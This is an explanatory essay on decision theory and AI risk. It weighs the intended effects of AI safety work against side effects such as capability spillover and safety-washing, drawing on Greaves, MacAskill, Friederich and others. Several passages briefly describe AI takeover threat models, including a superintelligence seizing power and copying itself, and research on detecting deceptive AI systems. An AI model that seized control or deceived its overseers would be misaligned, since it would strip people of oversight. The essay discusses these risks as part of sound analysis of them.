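# Do the Direct Effects of AI Safety Work on Catastrophe Risk Outweigh Its Side Effects?

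## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI safety work covers research, policy advice, teaching and grant-making that aim to make a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence less likely. A catastrophe here means human extinction, or an equally bad and lasting loss of control to AI systems. The work also has unintended effects, some of which may make a catastrophe more likely. Philosophers, donors and researchers disagree about whether the work lowers the risk on balance, and about whether anyone can tell.

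Suppose a donor is considering a million-dollar grant to a group that studies how to detect deception in AI systems. If things go as the group hopes, AI companies will use its methods to catch a dangerous system before releasing it, which slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe. This reduction is the grant's *direct effect*, the change in the probability of catastrophe that the donor and the group intend, by the route they intend. Every other consequence, foreseen or not, good or bad, is a *side effect*.

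Three possible side effects matter most. First, the research may make AI systems more capable as well as safer, since engineers can often improve a system more easily when they understand it better. This is called a *capability spillover*, and it could bring dangerous systems sooner. Second, the grant may enlarge the field by paying junior researchers to learn how advanced systems work, and some of them may later take jobs building those systems. Third, a company that can cite respected safety researchers examining its products may look more trustworthy than it is, and regulators or customers may then let it take risks they would otherwise have resisted. Any of the three could also turn out well. For example, a larger field may gain more safety researchers than it loses, and a company may test its systems more carefully to protect its reputation.

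The question is whether the direct effect is larger than the net harm of everything else. Let *d* be the amount by which the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe through the intended route. Let *s* be the amount by which all the side effects together raise it, after subtracting the ones that help. The grant prevents more risk than it creates if

*d* > *s*

Both quantities are absolute *probability shifts*, so a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9% is a shift of one in a thousand. If *d* is three in a million and *s* is one in a million, the grant lowers the risk by two in a million. If the side effects help on balance, *s* is negative, and the inequality holds for any grant whose direct effect is not harmful.

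### Direct, diffuse and side effects

AI researchers have their own terms for this, which overlap confusingly with the terms above. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that researchers writing safety papers fill in an "X-risk sheet", a questionnaire on how their work affects existential risk (a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential). The sheet has a section for "direct effects", the particular hazards or failures that the work makes less likely, and one for "diffuse effects", the background factors that it improves, such as the attitude to safety among the people who build AI, the cost of adding safety features, or the quality of monitoring tools. Hendrycks and Mazeika included diffuse effects because accidents in complex systems seldom have a single root cause. They think it is simplistic to demand that every piece of research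 prevent some specific failure.

Diffuse effects are not the same as side effects. The headings for direct and diffuse effects both cover ways of reducing risk, and a researcher may pursue a diffuse effect on purpose. One of the sample sheets covers a well-known paper on adversarial training, a method that makes neural networks more robust by training them on inputs altered to fool them. Hendrycks and Mazeika list field-building among its diffuse effects, because the paper gave other researchers a metric to work on. If a donor paid for the paper in order to build the field, that growth is part of the direct effect as defined above, even though it came about indirectly, but it is a side effect if the donor only wanted a more robust network. Harm comes under a separate heading, "Red Teaming", where authors describe a way their work could speed up AI capabilities or the arrival of existential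 risks.

The sheet that Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) completed for *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* shows the difference. They assembled 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments to test how well AI models predict events. The direct effect they named was protection against manipulative AI systems and against a decline in the public's ability to reason. The diffuse effect was better decisions by legislatures, regulators and company managers, which would lower the risk of a conflict that speeds up the weaponisation of AI. They intended both effects. They named a side effect only in the third answer, under "Red Teaming", where they conceded that better forecasting could make AI systems more capable in general. They added that safety researchers should stop working on the problem if such spillovers proved hard to avoid. But they weighed the two sides in words and put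 no number on either *d* or *s*.

### Expected value

The donor has to decide before knowing whether the research will succeed. The standard tool for such decisions is *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the group has a one in a hundred chance of finding a method that companies adopt, and that adoption would lower the probability of catastrophe by three in ten thousand. Multiplying the two gives a direct effect of three in a million. Suppose also that the group's results have a one in ten chance of speeding up AI development enough to raise the probability of catastrophe by one in a hundred thousand. The side effect is then one in a million. These figures are invented, but they show what an estimate of *d* or *s* would consist of.

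Expected value matters because nobody can choose acts by their actual consequences. In the 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two senses in which one act can be better than another. An act is objectively better if its consequences turn out better, and subjectively better if its consequences have the higher expected value given the agent's *credences* (degrees of belief) at the time of the decision. Only the subjective sense can guide a donor, and in that sense a grant that achieves nothing may still have been the right choice.

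### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves's paper concerns a worry about distant consequences. Her first example is a passer-by who helps an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point on their way home at a slightly different time, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. A different child is then born, leads a different life and has different descendants. The number of people whose existence depends on the help grows with each generation, and the difference they make, for good or ill, will almost certainly be far greater than the value of one safe crossing.

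The passer-by can still ignore these far effects. For every way that helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exactly matching way that walking past could. If the passer-by gives each equal credence, as a suitably restricted principle of indifference would require, the far effects cancel out in expected value and only the foreseeable benefit to the old lady remains. *Simple cluelessness* is this kind of ignorance about far consequences, where there is no more reason to expect good from one act than from the other.

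Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that the matching is not quite exact, because helping the lady makes it more likely that the passer-by will befriend her or fall in love with her son. He therefore proposes a looser test, on which cluelessness is simple when there is no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either act would tend to be substantially better. Cluelessness can be simple even when a lot depends on the choice. Friederich imagines Alice, who is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to an unmarked fork in the road. Her choice of road may decide whether she catches the boat, but she has no reason to prefer either one.

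According to Greaves, a choice between two acts involves *complex cluelessness* when it meets three conditions. We have some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other. We also have some reason to think the opposite. And it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets. When Greaves wrote, the standard calculation of the charity's cost-effectiveness counted the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, with each child gaining perhaps 60 years of life. But saving a child also changes the size of later generations. The child will probably grow up to have children, which makes those generations larger, but birth rates tend to fall when child mortality falls, which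 makes them smaller. Even if the net effect were known, it would be unclear whether a larger population is good or bad. In a talk to a student conference, Greaves (2020) listed some of the open questions: how a larger population affects economic growth, peace and conflict, and the risk of human extinction. Over thousands of generations, these effects could far exceed the 60 years that the child gains. By the time of the talk, the charity evaluator GiveWell had added several more consequences to its analysis, including stillbirths prevented and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Greaves welcomed this but thought it only slightly reduced what remained unknown.

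The arguments that the world has too many people are quite unlike the arguments that it has too few, so they don't cancel out by symmetry, and a person who finds both inconclusive need not give each side a credence of exactly one half. The side effects of the safety grant also seem to lack this symmetry. There is a definite mechanism by which the grant might give AI companies a better training method, and no matching mechanism by which refusing the grant would do so. There is an equally definite mechanism by which the grant might help them catch a deceptive system. So Greaves's first two conditions plausibly hold, and much of the dispute about safety work is over whether the third does too.

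It is less clear how much people should worry about complex cluelessness. Greaves observes that her three conditions also fit ordinary decisions, such as which job to accept or whether to have children, and that most people make these without feeling paralysed. She suggests that either the unease about large-scale altruism is excessive or it comes from something other than the three conditions.

### What the inequality takes for granted

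The difficulty in evaluating bednets comes mostly from what happens after they save a child, because the child's survival has further consequences that could be good or bad overall. In her talk, Greaves calls these "knock-on effects" and reserves "side effects" for consequences that come about in some other way. For example, health services paid for by foreign charities may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. For AI safety, the question about knock-on effects would be whether the long future that follows an averted catastrophe is worth having.

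The inequality presupposes that preventing the catastrophe is good, which not everyone accepts. On some theories of population ethics, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so the mere absence of future generations is no loss. Pessimists may also expect the future to contain more bad than good. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, reply that both doubts apply mainly to extinction. A large population may well exist whether or not AI systems take lasting control, and safety work is an attempt to make its lives go better, which is good on a wide range of theories. If we grant that success is valuable, the remaining question is whether the work is effective, that is, whether *d* exceeds *s*.

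Partly for this reason, Greaves leans tentatively towards interventions such as reducing the risk of extinction. Their far-reaching effects are their purpose, so a donor has at least some clue about the direction of those effects. Side effects may still bring the cluelessness back.

### Vague probabilities

The calculation for the grant used a single number for the chance that the research speeds up AI development, but a donor may feel unable to give one. Philosophers describe this state of mind with *imprecise credences*, which are degrees of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single function. The set is called the person's *representor*. When the evidence does not favour one function over another, both remain in the set.

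Suppose the donor's representor has just two members, and *d* is three in a million on both. On the optimistic one, the chance of a harmful speed-up is one in ten, as before, so *s* is one in a million and the grant lowers the risk by two in a million. On the pessimistic one, the chance is one in two, so *s* is five in a million and the grant raises the risk by two in a million.

The donor needs a further rule to get from such a set to a choice. Under the *unanimity rule*, also called maximality, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every member of the representor. Here the two members rank funding the group and refusing differently, so neither option is better than the other. The options are not equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to the grant would make funding better, but the two members still rank the options differently when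 *d* is raised to four in a million. If *d* were kept at three in a million and the pessimistic estimate of the chance were one in five, *s* would be two in a million at worst. Funding would then have the higher expected value on both members, and the donor could fund the group without deciding which member to believe.

Imprecise credences are one possible account of complex cluelessness, but the account is contested. A sceptic can answer that a rational person settles on some precise credences, however hard that feels, and then ranks the options by expected value as usual. Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right.

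### Three views

There are three competing views on how the direct effect of AI safety work compares with its side effects. The first, which Greaves and MacAskill defend, is that the direct effect outweighs the side effects, because work designed to make AI safer is more likely to succeed than to backfire. The second is that the side effects are as large as the direct effect. Friederich's argument that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfiring supports this view. The third is that the reasons on either side are too vague and too different from one another to show which effect is larger, so expected value favours neither funding the work nor leaving it alone.

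## The view that the direct effect decides the matter

People design safety work to lower the risk of catastrophe. Holders of the first view treat this as the main reason to expect *d* to exceed *s*, however little a donor knows about the remote consequences.

Greaves and MacAskill give the fullest defence of the view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that the impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today, and spending on AI safety is one of their main examples. They therefore had to show that a society can expect such spending to improve the far future, and by a lot.

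### Effects that do not fade

Most effects of an action become harder to predict as time passes, and the predictable difference between two actions may shrink to almost nothing within a century. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. They accept it for many decisions, but not for those that bear on extinction or on who controls advanced AI. Those decisions affect whether the world enters what they call a persistent state, a condition that would last an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example. Rule by a superintelligent AI is another, because such an AI could monitor all of society and copy itself indefinitely. The AI might seize power itself, or an authoritarian leader might use it to dominate the world and hand control to it before dying.

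Suppose the world may soon settle into one of two persistent states, one much better than the other. Anything that changes the odds between them then has an effect that lasts as long as the state does, so even a tiny *d* could matter enormously. The same is true of *s*, because a capability spillover that makes a takeover more likely changes the same odds.

### The estimate

Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what safety work achieves for its cost. They start from expert opinion. The median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers put the existential risk from human-level AI at 5%, and so did the median answer among people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks. They take 1% to 10% as the usual range of expert judgement and then go well below it, assuming only a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century. Their other assumption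 has no survey behind it. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives the probability shift:

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the probability by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). Multiplying that reduction by the expected number of future people gives the good done by $100. The paper's main estimate is 10²⁴ people, which gives some weight to the settlement of space and to conscious digital beings, and it makes spending $100 as good as saving a trillion lives. The most restrictive estimate is 10¹⁴, roughly the number of people who would live if humanity stayed on Earth for another million years at ten billion lives a century. With that estimate, spending $100 is as good as saving 100 lives. Bednets,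 the paper's benchmark for near-term good, save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, so safety work does 4,000 times as much good as bednets even on the restrictive estimate.

These figures come from the 2021 working paper, and a chapter with the same title later appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025). In 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion would have funded those grants for more than thirty years. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument, and they are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the best long-term projects already received a tenth of world output. Other estimates of the shift vary widely.

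The calculation has a more basic limit as a guide to whether *d* exceeds *s*, because it counts the futures in which the spending averts a catastrophe but leaves out those in which the spending causes one through some side effect. If the risk without the spending is 0.1%, futures that would have been safe make up the other 99.9% of the probability, and causing a catastrophe in only about one in 100,000 of them would cancel the spending's benefit. If the risk is 10%, the spending averts a catastrophe in one future in a thousand, and its side effects would have to ruin about one in 900 of the safe futures to cancel that.

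A low risk estimate is therefore a cautious assumption when comparing AI safety work with bednets, but not obviously so when asking whether *d* exceeds *s*. It may not be reckless either, because someone who thinks AI is that safe will probably also think that speeding it up does little harm, which would make both *d* and *s* smaller.

### Aiming at the far future

In her 2020 talk, Greaves argued that cluelessness is a reason to favour work of this kind. She considered several other responses first. A donor could guess at every long-run effect of bednets, including whether a larger population is good, and put the guesses into one model. Greaves is uncomfortable with this because she could just as well have made the opposite guesses. She might give a fifth of her salary to raise the future population while someone with different guesses gave as much to lower it, and both would have done better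 to agree on a third project. A donor could also ignore whatever nobody can estimate, which Greaves finds tempting but compares to searching only under the lamppost. A third response is to give up on effective giving, which she thinks is common and understandable but hopes is mistaken. She prefers to "go longtermist" and fund projects that aim directly at the far future.

In *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Greaves explained why she does not count cluelessness as an objection to longtermism. She said it should make confident longtermists less confident, but should do the same to people who are confident that near-term causes are best. It widens the spread of possible outcomes without taking away value "in any predictable way". Uncertainty tends to grow with time, but longtermists look for cases where it stops growing because an event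 such as extinction locks in what follows. She found it plausible but "very non-obvious" that cluelessness favours goals that look safer, such as world peace.

This is a good answer to a donor who hopes to avoid the problem by buying bednets, but a weaker argument that safety work lowers the risk. A wider spread of possible outcomes leaves the expected value unchanged only if the unknown effects average out to zero, and a specific mechanism such as capability spillover is a reason to expect that they don't. Aiming at the far future also makes a former knock-on effect the intended one, but the side effects remain just as hard to predict. Friederich goes further and argues that attempts to shape the long term are especially prone to backfiring.

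Greaves began the talk with PlayPumps, an example of good intentions going wrong. PlayPumps were roundabouts that pumped water when children played on them, and donors spent millions of dollars installing thousands of them across rural Africa. They turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced. People could discover this by comparing the two kinds of pump in use, but nobody can run a trial that compares a century with a given safety grant to a century without it.

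Greaves and MacAskill argue that if no project looks good on present information, a society can pay for research into which projects work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. To defeat their argument on grounds of intractability, a critic would therefore have to be nearly certain that no worthwhile project will ever turn up. This is a strong point in favour of strong longtermism, but a donor could accept it and still have no reason to fund AI safety now.

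### Unknown, arbitrary and imprecise probabilities

Another worry is *unawareness*, which means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or picturing them only roughly. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. Perhaps the best thing they could have done was hasten the scientific revolution, but that would not have occurred to them, and they might have spread Christianity by force instead. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a rational agent can include a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", and carry on calculating. The agent may later regret the choice, but so may anyone who acts on incomplete information. Even if the best options are ones that nobody has thought of, that doesn't make the known options any worse. Greaves and MacAskill also consider their own estimates reasonable after allowing for unawareness.

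The medieval example is a bigger problem for them than this reply suggests. A violent mission does harm, so the people in the example would have done better to stay at home. A catch-all possibility helps with cases like this only if the agent has some idea whether the possibilities it covers favour acting or refraining.

A donor might also dislike unknown odds as such. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, seems to count against safety work, whose chances of success are far less well known than those of bednets. Greaves and MacAskill think ambiguity aversion is irrational. But even if it is not, they say, altruists should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, not in the difference they make. If you will already win $100 when a ball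 drawn from the unknown urn is red, and someone offers you another $100 bet, you should bet on black in the same draw, because you then win $100 whatever happens. The second bet has unknown odds, yet it removes all the ambiguity from your position. The overall level of existential risk is already very ambiguous, and they see no reason to think that work to reduce the risk increases that ambiguity.

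Greaves and MacAskill take the arbitrariness of their own numbers more seriously. A critic can say that, without hard evidence, the argument only reflects what two philosophers happen to believe. They have "some sympathy" with this, but they think a set of probabilities can be unreasonable even when nobody has a watertight argument against it. To show how far a sceptic would have to go, they combine three unfavourable assumptions: there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and spending $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance. Each $100 then lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10¹⁷ (one in ten billion for the full $1 billion), which does as much good as saving 0.001 lives, less than the same money achieves when spent on bednets. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they note that the issue is contentious.

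The table shows how much depends on the number of future people. The last column applies the sceptic's two probabilities to the paper's larger populations as well.

| Expected future people | Lives saved per $100, shift of 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion | Lives saved per $100, shift of 1 in 10 billion per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 10 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 10 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.001 |

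They answer the problem of imprecise credences in nearly the same way. They take no position on whether a rational person may, or must, have such credences, but they do not think any reasonable representor contains a probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. They concede that this is less clear than the claim about precise credences. The concession makes sense, because a representor can include a function that would be strange to adopt as one's only opinion. If a donor's representor does include a function that gives the 0.001 figure, what the donor should do depends on the decision rule.

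All the numbers in this defence are reductions in risk. The sceptic's combination makes the benefit 100,000 times smaller, but with enough future people even a tiny benefit does more good than bednets. If $1 billion instead raised the probability of catastrophe by one in ten billion, then with 10²⁴ future people each $100 would do as much harm as ten million deaths. The donor with two probability functions in the first section faced this kind of disagreement over the sign of the effect.

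Greaves and MacAskill could reply that they have already ruled such functions out. Suppose a representor contains one function on which safety work does a great deal of good and another on which it does harm. Weighted averages of the two give every value in between, including 0.001 lives per $100. So if a representor must contain the averages of its members, and no reasonable representor contains a function that gives 0.001, then no reasonable representor contains both functions. But that reading takes the claim well beyond the argument for it. The unfavourable assumptions concern how small the benefit might be and give no reason to think that the work could not do harm on balance.

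### A specific benefit against a vague harm

Greaves and MacAskill give their reason for ruling out harm earlier in the paper, when they discuss simple cluelessness. They agree that the unforeseeable effects of a trivial choice cancel out. But funding safety research is not trivial in this sense, because it may make AI safer, as its funders intend, and there is no comparable reason to leave it unfunded. They accept that the uncertainties are severe, but find it "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity".

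The paper says little more in support of this remark, but other people have made similar arguments. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a post on an online forum, MichaelStJules (2021) asked whether safety work might raise the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale (an "s-risk"), partly by making humanity more likely to survive. A safety researcher answered with two comparisons. The first imagines two equally skilled teams with an hour to study the rules of a complicated new board game. One team reads the rulebook and plans, while the other throws it away and watches television. The planners have no feedback and some of their ideas may backfire, but anyone would still bet on them. The second imagines a firefighter who aims a hose at a burning wall without stopping to worry that anything could happen if the wall gets wet. On this account, a project with a clear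 and specific benefit should go ahead unless someone can point to a comparably clear, specific and strong harm, and the people behind the project have a duty to look hard for one.

The researcher did not claim that all safety work passes. An analysis of what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's memory and corrupts its goal, for example, is helpful on some plausible views and harmless on the rest. Other publications would be helpful on some views and harmful on others, though their authors may be able to edit out the dangerous part. The researcher thought most technical work was harmless in this way, whereas MichaelStJules thought nearly all of it could do harm on some reasonable view, and both agreed that this was the crux. MichaelStJules did suggest, in the researcher's favor, that indirect harms may deserve less weight than direct benefits, because long causal chains are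 fragile and effects that nobody has accounted for may push the other way.

The comparisons support the view that trying to prevent a disaster is usually better than not trying, but they leave out what makes AI safety difficult. Firefighters know what water does because they have put out many fires, while safety researchers lack comparable experience with AI catastrophes. Reading a rulebook does not make the game start sooner or teach the other team how to play, but safety research may speed up the development of dangerous systems or give their builders new methods. These are specific harms, so by the firefighter's own standard a donor has to weigh them.

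McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He looked for "robustly positive" actions, those very likely to be beneficial across a wide range of scenarios. He concluded that safety research qualifies, because it lowers the risk and "is unlikely to backfire", but that speeding up AI and slowing it down do not. Slowing it down might, for example, allow cheap hardware to accumulate until many careless groups could build a superintelligence. He gave no separate argument that safety research is unlikely to backfire, though he had just warned that a single missed consideration can make a seemingly beneficial action harmful.

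By McAleese's own figures, a safety project could backfire by bringing superintelligence forward. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. If a project brought superintelligence forward by a month, the rest of the field would lose a month of research, which would have lowered the risk by about a twelfth of a percentage point. The project would have to lower the risk by more than that through its own results to be worth doing, leaving aside the other dangers that an earlier superintelligence might remove.

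### Likelier success and a favourable expected shift

Suppose Greaves and MacAskill are right that success is likelier than counterproductivity. Whether the work lowers the risk in expectation also depends on how large the successes and the backfires are. Let *p* be the probability that a project lowers the risk of catastrophe overall, and *b* the average amount by which it does so when it does. Let *q* be the probability that it raises the risk overall, and *h* the average amount by which it does so. The expected reduction in risk, *d* − *s*, is then *pb* − *qh*, and the project is worth funding if

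*pb* > *qh*

They claim only that *p* is greater than *q*. Imagine a project with a 20% chance of lowering the risk by one in 100,000, a 5% chance of raising it by five in 100,000, and otherwise no effect. Success is four times as likely as harm, but the expected benefit is 2 in a million and the expected harm is 2.5 in a million, so the project makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. If the harm were three in 100,000, the expected harm would be 1.5 in a million and the project would be worth funding.

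The word "counterproductivity" is also ambiguous. It may mean a failure along the intended route, as when a method for detecting deception gives a company false confidence in a dangerous system. Success is the opposite of counterproductivity in this sense, and it is reasonable to think success more likely. But a project can succeed in this sense and still raise the risk through a side effect. Such a side effect may even be most likely when the research goes well, because a good method for understanding AI systems helps engineers who want to make them more powerful. If the word instead covers everything that leaves the risk higher overall, the comparison includes side effects, but it is much less obvious that success is more likely.

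A defender of the view could argue that *h* is no larger than *b*, because researchers choose their projects in the hope of a large benefit and nobody is trying to make the side effects large. That is a fair reason to expect many side effects to be modest, but an effect can be large without anyone intending it.

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, challenge the underlying appeal to intentions. They are replying to MacAskill's later argument that people sometimes benefit others as an end in itself but rarely harm them as an end in itself, which gives some ground for optimism about the long-term future. They grant this difference in motives but argue that harming is easier in practice than benefiting, so the accidental effects of what people do are more likely to be bad than good. This is a claim about actions in general and gives no figure for a particular safety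 grant. If it is right, a donor cannot assume that unknown side effects cancel out, and the direct effect has to be large enough to outweigh a likely net harm. Greaves and MacAskill do not estimate how bad a backfire would be, and they name their cost-effectiveness figures and the treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

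## The view that side effects are just as large

Greaves and MacAskill expect safety work to succeed more often than it backfires, largely because the people doing it are trying to make AI safer. Friederich finds this less reassuring. He argues that a dependable way to lower the risk of catastrophe operates alongside many other dependable causes, some of which can make the same action harmful. If he is right, *s* could easily be as large as *d*.

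### Sensitive and insensitive causes

A causal relation is *insensitive* if it would still hold under many changes in the circumstances. For example, flicking a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather or the colour of the bulb. Insensitivity is a matter of degree, and even this relation depends on electricity and an intact bulb. Smoking is a fairly insensitive cause of lung cancer, since it causes cancer in people with very different genes and surroundings. The distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, and James Woodward later worked it out in detail.

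A causal relation is *sensitive* if small changes in the circumstances would break it. Friederich returns to Greaves's passer-by and supposes that helping the old lady leads two strangers to meet and later have a child, Max. Max would not have been born without the help, but the same is true of countless other things people did on the street that day, so it would be arbitrary to call the help "the" cause of Max. Friederich thinks ethics can set such effects aside, because otherwise everyone would be responsible for almost everything. Cluelessness about them is also usually simple, which is reason enough for a donor to ignore them.

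Insensitive effects are different because people can partly foresee them. A couple deciding whether to have children know that children often give parents a sense of purpose and often bring money worries, because both happen to many kinds of couples. If the couple still can't tell which will matter more, their cluelessness is complex. According to Friederich, complex cluelessness typically involves insensitive effects like these. To have real reasons on both sides, a person needs some idea of how the good and bad effects would come about, and that usually requires causes that work in a regular way.

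### From a dependable benefit to dependable harms

A donor can affect the world a hundred years from now only by changing something today and hoping that the effects carry forward roughly as planned. This requires a chain of fairly insensitive causes, meaning causes that would still have their effects if circumstances were somewhat different. Friederich doubts that a Pleistocene hunter-gatherer had such a chain. He leaves open that people today have one, either because the risk of human extinction is unusually high now or because advanced AI will soon lock in civilisation's values for millions of years, but he argues that neither possibility would free a donor from complex cluelessness.

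His main example is research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The research is supposed to help in six steps:

1. Researchers learn whether the technique is feasible.
2. They tell policymakers that it is an option.
3. Governments draw up concrete plans.
4. They put the plans into effect by injecting aerosols (tiny particles) into the stratosphere.
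5. The aerosols deflect sunlight.
6. Temperatures end up lower than they would otherwise have been.

Other causal paths branch off from this one. At step 2, policymakers who start to see geoengineering as a real option may try less hard to cut emissions. At step 5, the aerosols change rainfall as well as temperature. Both effects could occur in many circumstances, so a donor can't dismiss them as freak accidents like the birth of a dictator.

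Suppose, for illustration, that the research has a one in ten chance of leading to a programme that cools the planet by half a degree, an expected benefit of 0.05 degrees. The research then reduces expected warming only if the weaker emissions cuts it causes add less than 0.05 degrees in expectation. Friederich thinks the combined effect of the various paths is extremely hard to estimate. A trial might help, but even a small one could weaken the world's resolve to phase out emissions, which is the side effect in question.

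In this example, the benefit depends on all six steps, while the harm to climate policy requires only the first two, so a programme that governments never carry out could still raise emissions. Similarly, a method for detecting deception in AI systems lowers the risk only if companies adopt it and it catches a dangerous system, but engineers may learn something useful for building stronger systems as soon as the research appears. Several more steps would have to follow before that knowledge caused a catastrophe, so the comparison does not show that the harm is more likely than the benefit.

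Friederich believes that work on existential risk usually has such mixed effects. Reducing nuclear stockpiles could weaken a country's ability to retaliate, making a first strike against it more attractive. Research on enhanced pathogens is meant to guard against pandemics but could cause a laboratory outbreak. Even warning people about a neglected danger may give someone malicious the idea of exploiting it.

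### Building AI first in order to build it safely

A developer that cares about safety might try to lead the field so that less careful rivals do not. Friederich points out that this could produce advanced AI before researchers have agreed on a robust way to keep it from pursuing catastrophic goals.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues against countries or companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, explains how the harm could come about. It uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of AI capabilities that developers can handle safely, while AI research in general increases the capabilities their systems have. Developers use risk evaluation to track both, so that they can hold back when their systems are about to leave the safe range. In a race they cannot hold back, so evaluation loses much of its value. Racing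 also leaves less time for safety research at each stage. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power towards capabilities research.

This account of how one safety strategy could be self-defeating is convincing, but the strategy is unusual because it deliberately involves developing AI quickly. A grant to study deception in AI systems speeds up development only if the research also advances AI capabilities, and how often that happens is an empirical question. The example is therefore strong evidence against racing for the sake of safety but only weak evidence against safety research.

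### Checking side effects against a record

Bednets also have systematic side effects, but Friederich thinks a donor can deal with them by studying places where a charity has already worked. He cites GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2021), a review that examined four possible harms.

| Possible harm | What GiveWell found |
|---|---|
| Mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide | Resistance makes nets roughly one-third less effective on average across sub-Saharan Africa, and the cost-effectiveness estimate allows for this |
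| Free nets distort local markets | The benefits probably outweigh the distortion, which the estimate leaves out |
| Unfair distribution causes problems in communities | The process is fairly well suited to sharing nets equitably, but may miss some villages |
| Distributions take skilled workers away from other duties | The work usually takes a few days in each area, and the cost to other duties is unknown |

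According to Friederich, the review concludes that none of these harms is likely to outweigh the benefit of the nets. That is a fair summary, although much of the review is informed judgement rather than measurement.

A fuller report, GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)*, with figures as of December 2023, estimates the size of several side effects. Children who sleep under nets may develop less immunity to malaria, and GiveWell lowers its estimate of the benefit by 4% for this. It raises the estimate by 9% for stillbirths prevented and by 20% for savings on treatment. These are rough guesses, but on GiveWell's figures the good side effects are much larger than the bad ones. The report also considers fires, allergic reactions and people using the nets for fishing, but leaves them out of the calculation, mostly because they seem minor. Manufacturers and charities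 distributed 2.5 billion nets between 2004 and 2021, and with a record that long, health programmes and the press would probably have noticed if fires had injured or killed many people.

So a long list of possible harms can add up to very little. But even the record for bednets is incomplete. GiveWell expects mass distribution to contribute to further insecticide resistance, but it adjusts only for resistance that has already developed. It also estimates that in places with high birth rates, parents probably have fewer than 0.5 additional births for each child who dies. That suggests saving children enlarges the population, at least at first, but we can't tell from a few decades of data whether this is good in the long run, which is Greaves's question.

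No AI catastrophe has happened, so AI safety work has no comparable record. Friederich is right about this part of the contrast, but the missing record affects *d* as much as *s*, because nobody can count the catastrophes that safety work has prevented. Side effects such as researchers moving to AI companies do leave evidence, even if their effect on the probability of catastrophe does not. The lack of a record is a reason to be unsure of both quantities, and it doesn't support a high estimate of *s* in particular.

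### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, describe how safety measures could do harm by working as intended. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from much higher would kill her, so it is better to refuse the chalk.

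They think AI safety may be in the same position, and their argument has four premises:

1. An AI system is sure to fail at some point, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
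4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The argument does not require certainty about how bad each failure would be. A fall from higher up a cliff is worse on average, even if we don't know whether there are spikes or pillows at the bottom. The argument also does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not obviously help them become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false.

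Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires very precise control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without aiming at anything. Using AI to improve safety might keep safety and danger in balance on average, but the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could lead to disaster.

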